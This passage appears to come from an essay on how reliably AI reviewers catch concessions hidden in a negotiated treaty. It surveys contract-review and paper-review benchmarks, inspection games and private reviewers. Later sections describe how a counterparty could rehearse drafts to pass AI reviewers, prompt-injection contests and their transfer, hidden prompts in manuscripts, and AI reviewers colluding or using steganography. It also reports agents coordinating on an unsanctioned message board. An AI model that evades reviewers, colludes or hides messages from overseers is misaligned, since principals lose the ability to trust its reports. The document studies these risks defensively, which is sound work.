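Mixed panels and dedicated objectors help only if a reviewer has a reasonable chance of finding the concession. If each reviewer finds a certain kind of concession only 5% of the time, three fully independent reviewers would together find it 14% of the time, and an objector would rarely have anything to object to. A reviewer's chances depend on how the draft hides the concession, and the star-systems treaty could hide one in at least five ways.

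### Five kinds of hidden concession

A *loaded definition* covers less (or more) than a reader would expect. An example is defining suffering as a state that a mind reports. To find a loaded definition, a reviewer has to invent cases and check whether the definition covers them.

Two clauses that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose clause 14 lets either community lease its systems to others, and under clause 22 the treaty binds only its signatories. Both terms are ordinary, but the counterparty could lease its 600 systems to a company that never signed, and the company could create suffering minds there without anyone breaking the treaty. A reviewer that reads clauses one at a time will miss this. A treaty with 200 clauses has 19,900 pairs of clauses. An AI system could check them all, but if it raised a false alarm on 1% of the pairs, the principal would have about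 200 false alarms to read.

A *missing protection* leaves no suspicious sentence to find, so the reviewer has to know what a complete treaty would contain. If the draft doesn't say what happens when the counterparty breaks the ban, the principal gives up 100 systems with no right to get them back. Such gaps are expensive in ordinary contracts too. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli et al., 2025) cites an American case, Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, in which a contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (losses that follow indirectly from a breach). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee for the work.

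A clause can also give one side a *procedural power*. Suppose clause 32 lets the counterparty choose the date of each inspection. The clause looks routine because somebody has to choose the date, but the counterparty could use it to postpone every inspection by 50 years. The reviewer has to consider how the counterparty could use the power.

Finally, terms that look fair can still rest on a misjudgment of what the principal values. Suppose the ban has no loopholes. In the earlier arithmetic, the treaty is worth 400 to the principal, and having no treaty is worth 500 − 500*w* in the worst case, where *w* is the amount the principal subtracts for each system with suffering minds. With the same treaty text, the principal should sign if *w* is 0.5, because having no treaty is worth only 250, but should not sign if *w* is 0.1, because having no treaty is worth 450.

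### What only the brief can tell a reviewer

The principal's brief helps a reviewer find all five kinds of concession. But a reviewer can often find a loaded definition, a harmful combination or a missing protection without the brief, by comparing the draft with its stated purpose or with other treaties. For example, most principals would want to know if the parties promise in the preamble to end suffering but the definition excludes minds that cannot report it.

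That comparison is not enough for procedural powers and prices. A principal that wants suffering minds found eventually might accept late inspections, while one that counts every year of suffering would refuse them. Without the brief, a reviewer can notice that only one side sets the dates, but it cannot tell whether the principal would object, nor can it work out *w* from the treaty.

Company legal teams already use something like a brief, called a review playbook. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) describes a test on ten real procurement contracts, using a standard set of checks from such a playbook. A company that signs hundreds of similar contracts can correct its playbook after each mistake, but a community dividing up star systems for the first time has no such experience to draw on.

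Every reviewer that reads the brief inherits any gap in it, whoever built the reviewer. Suppose 5% of the terms the principal would refuse concern matters the brief leaves out, and no reviewer can recognise these as concessions. Suppose also that each reviewer misses 18% of the other concessions and that the product rule holds for those.

| Reviewers | Missed with a complete brief | Missed with the 5% gap |
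| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% | 22.1% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 9 | less than 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Adding reviewers brings the miss rate down towards 5% but never below it. Disagreements between the reviewers will not reveal the concessions they still miss. Telling one reviewer to object does not help much if it argues from the same brief as the others.

An error in the brief can do more damage than a gap. If the delegate interviewed the principal and recorded *w* as 0.5 when the true figure is 0.1, every reviewer will approve exchanging 100 systems for a ban and object to an even split without a ban, even though the principal would prefer the even split.

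The principal could have a second system interview it separately and write another brief, then compare the two. It could also ask each reviewer to list the important terms on which the brief gives no guidance. These steps take little effort, but they cannot bring out every preference, because until somebody asks, a principal may not know what it thinks about a subject such as minds that cannot report pain.

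### When the question names the clause

Reviewers have the easiest job when someone tells them what to look for. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models this way on 102 real commercial contracts. Each question concerned one of 41 types of clause, such as uncapped liability. The model received the whole contract and had to quote the relevant sentences or answer that there was no related clause. Trained law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, had marked the correct sentences. For about 70% of the 4,128 questions, the contract contained no such clause.

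Liu and colleagues counted a clause as found only if the model quoted all of the marked text. They report F1 and F2, which gives recall more weight than F1 does. If both scores pool all the questions, they are enough to calculate how often each model quoted the clause in full and how often it quoted something when the contract had no such clause. The table gives these calculated rates for six of the models.

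| Model | F1 | Quoted the clause in full | Wrongly answered that there was none | Quoted something when there was none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 70% | 7.2% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 69% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking mode | 0.540 | 49% | 11.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 62% | 2.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 71% | 1.1% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 31% | 0% | 85% |

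One compressed version of Qwen3 8B wrongly answered that there was no related clause 30.6% of the time, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of laziness or low confidence. Gemma 3 4B never made this error because it quoted something in response to nearly every question, whether or not the clause existed, so its result is less impressive than Liu and colleagues suggest.

When a draft lacks a protection, the correct answer to a question about it is "no related clause." If the principal asks which clause gives it a remedy when the counterparty breaks the ban, a reviewer that quotes an unrelated clause makes the protection look present. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never overlooked a clause completely, but it would have been a poor choice for this question. A principal should test reviewers on drafts that lack a protection as well as on drafts that contain a bad term.

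The averages also hide large differences between types of clause. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of about 0.9 on simple items such as the governing law. Both it and Gemma 3 12B scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. These clauses are rare, so the scores probably rest on few examples, but the clauses are also among the riskiest.

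Newer models do fairly well on the related task of deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), the best of ten open models, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time. A principal could turn each item in its brief into such a statement, but somebody would still have to think of writing "the ban covers minds that cannot report suffering" before a model could check it.

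### When nobody has named the flaw

Models do worse when they have to work out for themselves what is wrong. For *ContractScrub*, experienced lawyers wrote contracts containing errors that a final read-through should catch, such as misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language. Only one frontier model found more than 60% of them, averaged across the types of error. The test has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (2026), a language model report that lists the test among its benchmarks. A reader can recognise all of these errors without knowing anything about the client or the law. A reviewer that misses many of them seems unlikely to be reliable at finding concessions that take more thought.

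Roy Choudhury and colleagues used a much larger collection, with flaws planted in more than 7,500 contracts. The flaws were ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistencies, and each conflicted with either another part of the contract or the law. In the simplest test, four models from three developers said whether a contract had a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1, about 0.64 on one of the two sets of contracts, and a recall above 90%.

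That recall is misleading. For ambiguities that conflicted with the law, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for about 92% of the altered contracts and 95% of the unaltered ones. Always answering yes would have given a slightly higher F1. Some of the original contracts presumably had flaws of their own, but the model's answers were still useless for identifying the altered contracts.

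The models also had to point out each flaw and explain it. Other models graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and the average grades were 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A principal who judges a review by how well it reads could trust an incomplete one. Giving the models a worked example made them miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms.

All four models are now old, and an AI system wrote the flaws, so they may differ from those a skilled lawyer would hide. Roy Choudhury and colleagues also point out that they tested each flaw in isolation, and they suggest that later tests include flaws that interact, such as an ambiguous definition that causes an inconsistency elsewhere. We can therefore learn little from their results about clauses that are harmful only in combination.

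### When the risk depends on the client

The best evidence on client-specific risks comes from a small Japanese project. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes an open model for Japanese law that runs on a single graphics card. The model passed the multiple-choice section of the Japanese bar exam for 2024, 2025 and 2026. It also drafted contracts well, scoring 0.829, compared with 0.978 for Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model. It was weakest at contract review.

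In the review test, the model acted as counsel for a startup. It received a description of the startup's situation and one clause from the counterparty, and had to list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. The clauses came from model contracts that the Japanese government publishes with an official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5 turned each commentary into a checklist of three to six points and graded the answers against it.

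On the 93 clauses reserved for testing, XLaw-JP covered 24% of the points, Opus covered 47.5%, and the other open models covered between 17% and 23%. XLaw-JP was weakest on clauses tilted against the client, which a principal most needs a reviewer to catch.

One example concerned a trademark licence. Under Japanese law, if a licensee misuses a trademark, anyone can ask to have the registration cancelled, so the owner needs some control over how the licensee uses the mark. XLaw-JP wrote a fluent review covering royalties, scope and quality control but missed this risk, which Opus found.

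Shin tried to improve the model with practice on planted problems. Shin took 322 sound clauses and inserted into each one of 26 one-sided terms, such as uncapped liability for one party or a right to cut prices unilaterally. Shin then trained the model on 373 reviews that covered every required point. It scored 24.2% on the review test, compared with 24.0% for the base model. After a second round with 34 types of problem and 557 reviews, it scored 24.0%.

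Shin attributes this to the official checklists, which emphasise consequences specific to startups, such as how a clause would affect a later sale of the company or a stock-market listing. A model can learn to recognise uncapped liability in general without learning what a particular client stands to lose. This makes the brief more important, and it suggests that training an objector on planted concessions may not be enough. OpenAI's CriticGPT did get better at finding bugs after training on inserted ones, but recognising a bug doesn't require knowing who will run the program.

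The result comes from one small model and one author. The model also wrote its own training reviews, so lessons written by lawyers might work better. Opus wrote the checklists and graded all the answers, including its own, so its score may be too high. But a valid objection that was not on the checklist earned nothing, so Opus's score of 47.5% does not mean that it missed half of the real risks.

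### Long documents and planted errors

AI reviewers of scientific papers also have to compare statements many pages apart, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly than they have tested AI reviewers of treaties. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper contained the evidence needed to catch its errors. For example, the abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times faster while the results showed 2.25. Two open models from different developers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers.

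When the prompt only asked for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. When it also told them to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and claims about figures against the figures, the same models caught 22.2%. This supports the view that the reviewer's task matters. But even with the more demanding task, the models still missed 78% of the errors, and extra scrutiny may also produce more false alarms.

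Detection rates varied a lot by type of error. With the ordinary prompt and no images, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence claiming that accuracy falls in a setting where the tables show it rising, so a panel of the two would have missed them all. Pixtral's lead may be partly an artefact, since Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged which reviews had caught them. However, Alharbi checked 63 of those judgements and agreed with 92%.

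The models' overall scores were even less useful than their comments. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text. A principal should ask a reviewer for specific findings rather than rely on a grade for the whole treaty. More reassuringly, neither the scores nor the error detection changed when Alharbi attributed the papers to prestigious or unknown institutions.

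Stronger models catch far more errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted false claims, faulty reasoning, altered mathematics and experimental flaws in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it received the whole paper in one prompt. It caught 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a system that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. OpenAIReview also raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate from 54.3% to 68.1%. A similar summary could help a treaty reviewer recall how clause 2 defines suffering when it reaches the ban in clause 9.

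Nguyen and colleagues also combined the findings of six models from six developers, which together caught 83.3% of the errors. The other five models caught about two-fifths of what GPT-5.5 had missed, though some of this gain may come simply from reading each paper six times. If the models' misses had been unrelated, all six would have missed only about 0.7% of the errors, rather than 16.7%. These results give some support to both the case for mixed panels and the case against them. The combined figure is higher than the 57% that Song's best pair of reviewers found, though the texts and errors were different.

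False alarms remain a problem. When the researchers opened OpenAIReview to the public, its comments received 1.44 likes for every dislike, and users complained mostly about false or trivial criticisms. The models in the planted-error test ran without their reasoning modes, and their developers have since released stronger models, so current systems may catch more errors.

A small test of newer models offers some support for this. In *VADE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra checked 50 finance questions, along with their reference answers and grading rules, for mistakes. Both models found all five problems that human experts had found, but they also flagged other questions in which the experts saw no problem. Five problems are too few to show that these models rarely miss anything, because a reviewer that misses a quarter of all problems would still find all five about 24% of the time.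 The problems were also unintentional mistakes, such as grading rules that required details the question had not asked for.

### Comparisons with lawyers

If AI reviewers miss a lot, lawyers may too. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), by the researchers who ran the 2024 playbook test, states that the models in that test matched or exceeded the accuracy of junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers. Recent comparisons are harder to interpret. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* describes an April 2026 study in which Ivo, a specialised legal tool, reviewed contracts almost as well as an experienced attorney and much better than Anthropic's Claude for Word. A comparison with one attorney reveals little about how a tool compares with lawyers in general.

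Companies that sell legal software have published some of the other results. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 11 AI systems and 3,282 pairwise comparisons of reviews, and the company concludes that general-purpose models get the most important provisions wrong. In Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026), a vendor reports that such models often identified the right topic but missed the legal standard. That would be a serious weakness in a treaty reviewer, which might confirm that the draft addresses suffering without noticing how it does so. But these vendors benefit when general-purpose models look bad, and a pairwise comparison can show which of two reviews is better but not what both missed.

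Other tests measure different skills. Leodex's *Stanford Study* reports that AI answers to 40 questions about contract law beat those of 16 law professors in about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. In a drafting test described in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), specialised tools gave explicit risk warnings in 83% of high-risk tasks and general-purpose tools in 55%, while the human lawyers gave none. The lawyers may have thought their job was only to draft. Still, a system that gives unprompted warnings while drafting might also do so while reviewing.

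No published test appears to show which buried terms reviewers from several providers all miss in the same contract. Researchers have planted many flaws, but not to defeat a particular principal's wishes, and nobody in these tests rewrote a flawed draft after learning what the reviewers had missed. A principal estimating how well a panel would review a treaty has to extrapolate from tests on scientific papers, single clauses and drafting errors.

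### Whether people act on a reviewer's comments

A reviewer can also find a concession and have its warning ignored. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game they could use an *advisor*, which suggested a move before they chose one, in another a *coach*, which commented on a move they had drafted, and in the third a *delegate*, which made the move for them. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided each turn whether to use the one available.

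The coach is the closest of the three to a reviewer. But the game assigned each chip an exact value, so the coach had a perfect brief, which no treaty reviewer will have.

In an earlier study without AI help, groups achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to the coach achieved about 2.6 percentage points more and groups with the advisor 0.6 points more, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Groups with the delegate achieved 8.4 points more, which was statistically significant by itself but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

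One reason may be that players often stuck with their own moves after hearing from the coach. They kept their original offer 69.5% of the time and their original response to someone else's offer 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended something different. The delegate proposed larger and less even trades that left both sides better off, and Zhu and colleagues think players with an advisor or a coach filtered out many such offers by editing or ignoring the advice. Players still preferred to keep control. When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44% picked the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach.

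People may take comments more seriously when they are deciding on a treaty than when they are playing for a bonus of a few dollars. They would also have more time to think. But a principal that has spent months negotiating may be reluctant to reopen the talks over a definition. It could commit in advance to answering each of the reviewer's findings in writing before it signs.

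## What changes when the counterparty writes the draft to pass review

Almost all the tests of AI reviewers used flaws that nobody had chosen for their ability to get past a particular reviewer. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT came closest, because they looked for bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. A manipulative counterparty could go much further. Most of the systems likely to be used as reviewers are commercial products, so it can buy access to the same ones and try draft after draft on them. It then brings to the negotiation only a draft in which none of them found the hidden concession. If the counterparty can do this kind of *rehearsal*, a reviewer's miss rate mostly determines how many drafts the counterparty has to write.

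### A hundred drafts

Suppose two reviewers each miss 18% of hidden concessions and their misses are unrelated, so both miss the same concession 3.2% of the time. The counterparty writes 100 drafts, each hiding an unrelated concession, and runs them all on its own copies of the two reviewers. The chance that the copies catch all 100 concessions between them is 0.968 to the power of 100, or about 4%, so the counterparty has a 96% chance of finding at least one draft that passes. If the reviewers find the same cases hard and both miss 9%, the chance that they catch all 100 is less than one in 10,000.

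On average, the counterparty has to write 31 drafts before the unrelated reviewers approve one, and 11 before the related reviewers do. Using unrelated reviewers therefore means it has to write 20 more drafts, which is very little extra work for an AI system that writes treaties.

Independence between reviewers protects the principal much better on a large panel. With ten reviewers, the counterparty would need an average of about 28 million drafts to get one past all of them if their misses are unrelated, but only 29 drafts under the hard-and-easy figures.

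This arithmetic assumes that a draft that passes the copies will also pass the real reviewers. AI systems give different answers on different runs, so some drafts will pass once by luck, but the counterparty can repeat each test and keep only the drafts that pass every time. The arithmetic also treats each draft as an independent attempt. This overstates the counterparty's chance of success if the drafts are all variations on one loophole, because a reviewer that understands the loophole may catch every version, and understates it if the counterparty learns from the objections, because its later drafts should be better.

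Scientific publishing offers some evidence of such learning, because AI systems now help to review papers and authors can consult similar systems before submitting. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records, and cites controlled studies in which repeated feedback from an AI reviewer helped manuscripts get more favourable assessments. It concludes that fixed tests can overstate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can observe, query and adapt to them.

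*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to mislead 13 AI models with text placed in emails, files and web pages. An attempt succeeded if the model did something harmful, usually without revealing this in its answer to the user. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would if each new draft had the same chance of passing.

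But nobody succeeded against Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios, despite about 12,000 attempts overall. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their attempts evenly, only about seven scenarios would have remained unbeaten. Some targets therefore seem to withstand repeated attempts. A counterparty that would accept any concession can look for whatever the reviewers overlook, whereas one that needs a particular loophole in the ban on suffering may never find a version that passes.

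The contestants were trying to make a model obey planted instructions, not overlook a bad clause. They also knew more about each model's situation than a real attacker usually would, and Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

### A reviewer that the counterparty could not test

The principal could add a *private reviewer*, which the counterparty cannot query. It may miss 18% of ordinary concessions, but with the hard-and-easy figures it misses half (0.09/0.18) of those that have already passed a public reviewer. That is still much better than a panel of public reviewers, which a fully rehearsed draft would pass every time.

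The private reviewer's value depends on how much the counterparty has rehearsed and on whether the private reviewer has trouble catching the same concessions as the public ones. In the last column of the table, the private reviewer also misses 18% of all concessions, but all the concessions that are hard for the public reviewers to catch are easy for it to catch.

| Public reviewers that the draft has passed | Drafts tried, on average | Private reviewer's misses, same hard cases | Private reviewer's misses, different hard cases |
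| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 6 | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 11 | 82% | 11% |
| 3 | 14 | 89% | 10% |

A counterparty that rehearses its draft on public reviewers selects concessions that those reviewers tend to miss. If the private reviewer tends to miss the same ones, rehearsal on three public reviewers reduces its catch rate to about one concession in nine. If it tends to miss different ones, it catches a larger share of rehearsed concessions than of ordinary ones. The principal therefore needs a reviewer that is both private and different from the public ones. A private copy of a familiar model under a new name would probably not be enough.

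Training a reviewer on unpublished data might achieve both. For example, a developer could use confidential records of how parties exploited the wording of earlier treaties. Nobody appears to have shown that this changes which concessions are hard for a reviewer, and a reviewer built from a public model may inherit that model's weaknesses. The principal would also have to trust the developer not to sell access to the counterparty.

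### Whether text that misleads one model misleads others

The competition provides some evidence on how well rehearsal carries over to other models. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 of the successful inputs on all 13 contest models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2. These two come closest to a private reviewer, because contestants could not practise on them during the contest. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the inputs and Kimi K2 on 35%. Both had close relatives in the contest, so a model unlike any of the contestants' targets might have done better.

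Inputs that misled strong models worked on weaker ones far more often than the reverse. None of the inputs that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most easily misled models, worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 inputs that had misled Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an input that overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. They also warn that these rates may overstate how well inputs transfer, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others.

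If the same holds for hidden concessions, a private reviewer weaker than the best commercially available model offers limited protection, because the counterparty can test its drafts on that model first. Few principals could obtain a stronger reviewer. A developer could offer an unreleased model, but the developer would then decide who may use it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that, in an earlier public contest, successful inputs also carried over well between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) gives a possible reason. If two models represent texts in similar ways internally, the same texts should mislead both. The paper's similarity measure counts how often two models agree about which other texts are closest to a given one. A principal could use this measure to look for a private reviewer that differs from the public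 ones, if the developers gave access to the models' internal representations.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes changing what a model reads from changing its internal representation of that input. In a simple mathematical model, two networks that compute exactly the same function are always misled by the same inputs. A change to one network's internal representation is very unlikely to work on the other, because each may arrange its representations differently. The paper also cites evidence that misleading text transfers well between models that handle both text and images, but misleading images do not. This is a problem for treaty reviewers, because the counterparty influences them through text that they all read in the same form.

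None of these studies tests whether a clause written to get past one reviewer also gets past another. A principal could find out by paying a team to hide concessions in practice drafts, test the drafts on public reviewers and submit those that pass to the private reviewer. The share of these that the private reviewer also passes would directly estimate the figure assumed to be 50% in the hard-and-easy model.

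### Why unpredictable inspection helps

Arms-control analysts began studying a similar problem in the 1960s, and the field that grew out of their work now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this field. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks another party that may gain by breaking the rules, and each side chooses its strategy with the other's in mind.

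Suppose the counterparty will submit two drafts and the principal can get a private review of only one. The review catches everything. The counterparty wants to hide a single concession, and it gains 1 if the concession goes unnoticed and loses 1 if the principal finds it. If the principal always reviews the same draft, whether the first or the second, the counterparty hides the concession in the other one.

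*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives a formula for such cases, which gives a one-in-three chance of reviewing the first draft. If the counterparty cheats at once, it gains 1 two times out of three and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of one-third. If it waits, it can cheat safely only if the principal has already used the review, so its average gain is again one-third, compared with 1 under a predictable schedule.

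The principal does even better if it can announce these odds and commit to them. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds the other side can verify, to decide each time whether to inspect. The other party then obeys the rules while any inspections remain, and breaks them at every opportunity once they have run out. So a principal that negotiates many deals with the same counterparty should hide the fact that it has used its last private review. For a single irreversible treaty, the principal should run a private review of the final text and randomize only the choice of private reviewer.

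Choosing at random from a list of *public* reviewers helps less. If the counterparty rehearses on only one of ten equally likely reviewers, its draft passes about 55% of the time under the hard-and-easy figures. But it can rehearse on all ten, and would then need only 29 drafts on average to find one that passes all of them.

A private reviewer can also become known over time. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes random ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A counterparty might recognise a private reviewer from the style of its objections, or train an imitation on those objections and test drafts against it. The principal can slow this by using the private reviewer only on the final text and telling the counterparty only which clause is disputed and what harm it would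 cause.

### What the counterparty loses if it is caught

Inspection deters cheating only if getting caught is expensive. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state gains *d* from a violation that the inspector misses and loses *b* from one that the inspector detects. If the miss rate is *β*, cheating does not pay when

*β* < *b* / (*b* + *d*)

At a miss rate of 18%, the loss needs to be only about a fifth of the gain. At 50%, it has to be larger than the gain, and at 82%, it has to be more than four and a half times the gain.

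In an ordinary negotiation, *b* is close to zero. If a reviewer objects to the definition of suffering, the counterparty apologises for the unclear wording and sends a new draft. It has lost nothing by trying, so even a very good reviewer gives it no reason to be honest. The principal can change this by saying in advance that it will abandon the whole trade if it finds a concession the counterparty must have hidden deliberately. In the star-systems case, the counterparty would then risk losing the 100 extra systems that an honest treaty would give it.

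Limiting the number of drafts also makes each rejection hurt the counterparty more, because it has fewer attempts left. If a private reviewer misses half of all rehearsed drafts and the counterparty may submit one, the concession gets through half the time. If the counterparty may submit three drafts with unrelated concessions, at least one gets through 87.5% of the time. The limit stops the counterparty from using the negotiation to rehearse on the private reviewer, though it can still rehearse on public reviewers before submitting anything.

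Honest parties also need redrafts, though, and reviewers raise false alarms, which Avenhaus adds to the model. Suppose the private reviewer misses half of all concessions and wrongly objects to one honest draft in ten, and the counterparty loses as much from a false alarm as from being caught. To deter cheating, that loss must be at least a quarter larger than the gain from cheating. An honest counterparty would then lose a tenth of that amount on average, even though it did nothing wrong, and might reasonably refuse to negotiate on those terms. A fairer rule would let the counterparty correct any clause the reviewer flags, with a program to confirm that nothing else has changed. The principal would reserve the heavier penalty for concessions that a person has confirmed.

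### What secrecy costs in trust

A counterparty that hears of an objection from a private reviewer cannot tell whether the reviewer exists. The principal could invent objections to get better terms or delay the signing. An honest counterparty also cannot check its own draft against the reviewer beforehand, so it may learn of a real problem only when the deal is nearly finished. It may not want an unknown system to read its confidential terms. If it responds with private reviewers of its own, both sides will face late objections that neither can trace.

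Most of this secrecy is unnecessary, because the principal only has to hide which system is the reviewer. It could publish the rules, the odds and the number of systems in the pool, and leave a sealed record of its choice with the neutral mediator before the draft arrives. Each objection would quote the clause and describe the harm, so the counterparty could judge it from the text without knowing which system raised it. If the principal wanted to use the same reviewer again, the mediator would have to keep the record sealed.

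*Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* supports this kind of openness. In its model, an inspector that chooses at the same time as the other side cannot always deter a violation, even if its inspections might detect one. An inspector that announces its strategy in advance and credibly commits to it can deter the violation with certainty. The parties may also need somebody they both trust to run the draw. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Watches?* that institutions play a disproportionate role in arms-control inspections between adversaries, and infer that an inspecting institution's credibility matters. Their paper came out of a short online research sprint, so the finding is preliminary.

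### How separate reviewers stop being separate

Even a private reviewer with unusual training is of little use if it sees someone else's conclusions before forming its own. Those conclusions usually come from the delegate's justification. A principal may attach the delegate's notes to save the reviewer time, but if the counterparty has persuaded the delegate that the definition of suffering is standard, every reviewer will read that claim in the notes.

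AI reviewers do seem to follow such guidance. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research in which AI reviews of scientific papers were far more likely than human reviews to repeat limitations that authors had pointed out. A delegate that lists three minor weaknesses in its treaty may therefore get a review that repeats those three. Starting the reviewer in a new session, as Song did, avoids this problem only if nobody pastes in a summary of the earlier conversation. The reviewer should record its findings from the draft and the brief before reading the delegate's explanation.

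The parties' identities may also affect the review. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites a study in which identical papers got higher ratings when their authors came from prestigious institutions. Alharbi did not find this effect in two open models, so it may depend on the reviewer. Replacing the parties' names with neutral labels is an easy precaution when the rest of the text does not reveal who they are.

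The counterparty can also put instructions to the AI reviewer in the draft itself. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 academic manuscripts on a public preprint site. Some only asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the instructions were traps for human reviewers who were improperly using AI. The paper rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the manuscripts' authors.

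A program can remove invisible text before a reviewer reads the draft, but visible text can influence a reviewer too. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with reworded abstracts. The reviewers were highly vulnerable to superficial rewording, even though it added no hidden instructions and left the science unchanged. A treaty's preamble, like an abstract, comes before the main text. The counterparty could use it to claim that the parties have adopted "the most comprehensive protection of sentient minds ever agreed". That claim binds nobody but may make a reviewer less suspicious of clause 2. To check for this effect, the principal could give one reviewer only the binding clauses and compare its findings with those of a reviewer that read the whole draft.

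Reviewers may also communicate with each other. Even honest communication can do harm if it comes too early, since a reviewer that reads another reviewer's clean report may search less thoroughly. Putting reviewers in separate sessions may not prevent them from communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

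### Collusion

Communication is more dangerous when the systems have a reason to work together against the principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among groups of AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among systems with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among systems with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation in a setting that depends on competition, such as a market. The paper also lists collusion as a risk for safety schemes that set AI systems against each other, which is how an objector is supposed to work.

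In a treaty review, the delegate and the reviewer could collude if both did better when deals closed. The delegate would defend the draft, and the reviewer would raise a few minor objections and withdraw them. The reviewer could also collude with the counterparty's own system, especially if both were copies of one model. Complete separation is impossible because the reviewer has to read what the counterparty's system wrote. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content, as a form of collusion, and a long treaty has plenty of room for hidden messages.

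Collusion can look exactly like a shared blind spot from the outside, because in both cases several systems approve the same bad clause. Using a different kind of model may help with a shared blind spot, but it does little about two systems that both benefit if the deal is signed. To tell them apart, the principal can adapt the name-swapping test for favouritism by planting a concession in a practice draft and giving the draft to fresh copies of the reviewer, with and without the delegate's name. If the reviewer objects only when the name is missing, it is able to spot the concession, so a blind spot doesn't explain its silence about the named draft. The test may fail if the reviewer can tell practice drafts from real ones, so the principal should make the practice drafts look like genuine negotiations and mix them in with real work.

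## What a clean review is worth before an irreversible signature

A principal that has kept its reviewers apart still has to turn their reports into a decision. If no reviewer objects, the result is a *clean review*, and the signature that follows may be irreversible. The value of a clean review depends on how the reviewers' verdicts are combined and on how well anyone can know what the reviewers miss.

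### One objection or two

With three reviewers, a veto rule stops the signature after one objection, and a majority rule stops it after two. Suppose each reviewer misses 18% of hidden concessions and wrongly objects to 5% of sound drafts, with false alarms independent between reviewers. The "same hard cases" column uses the earlier figures for hard and easy cases.

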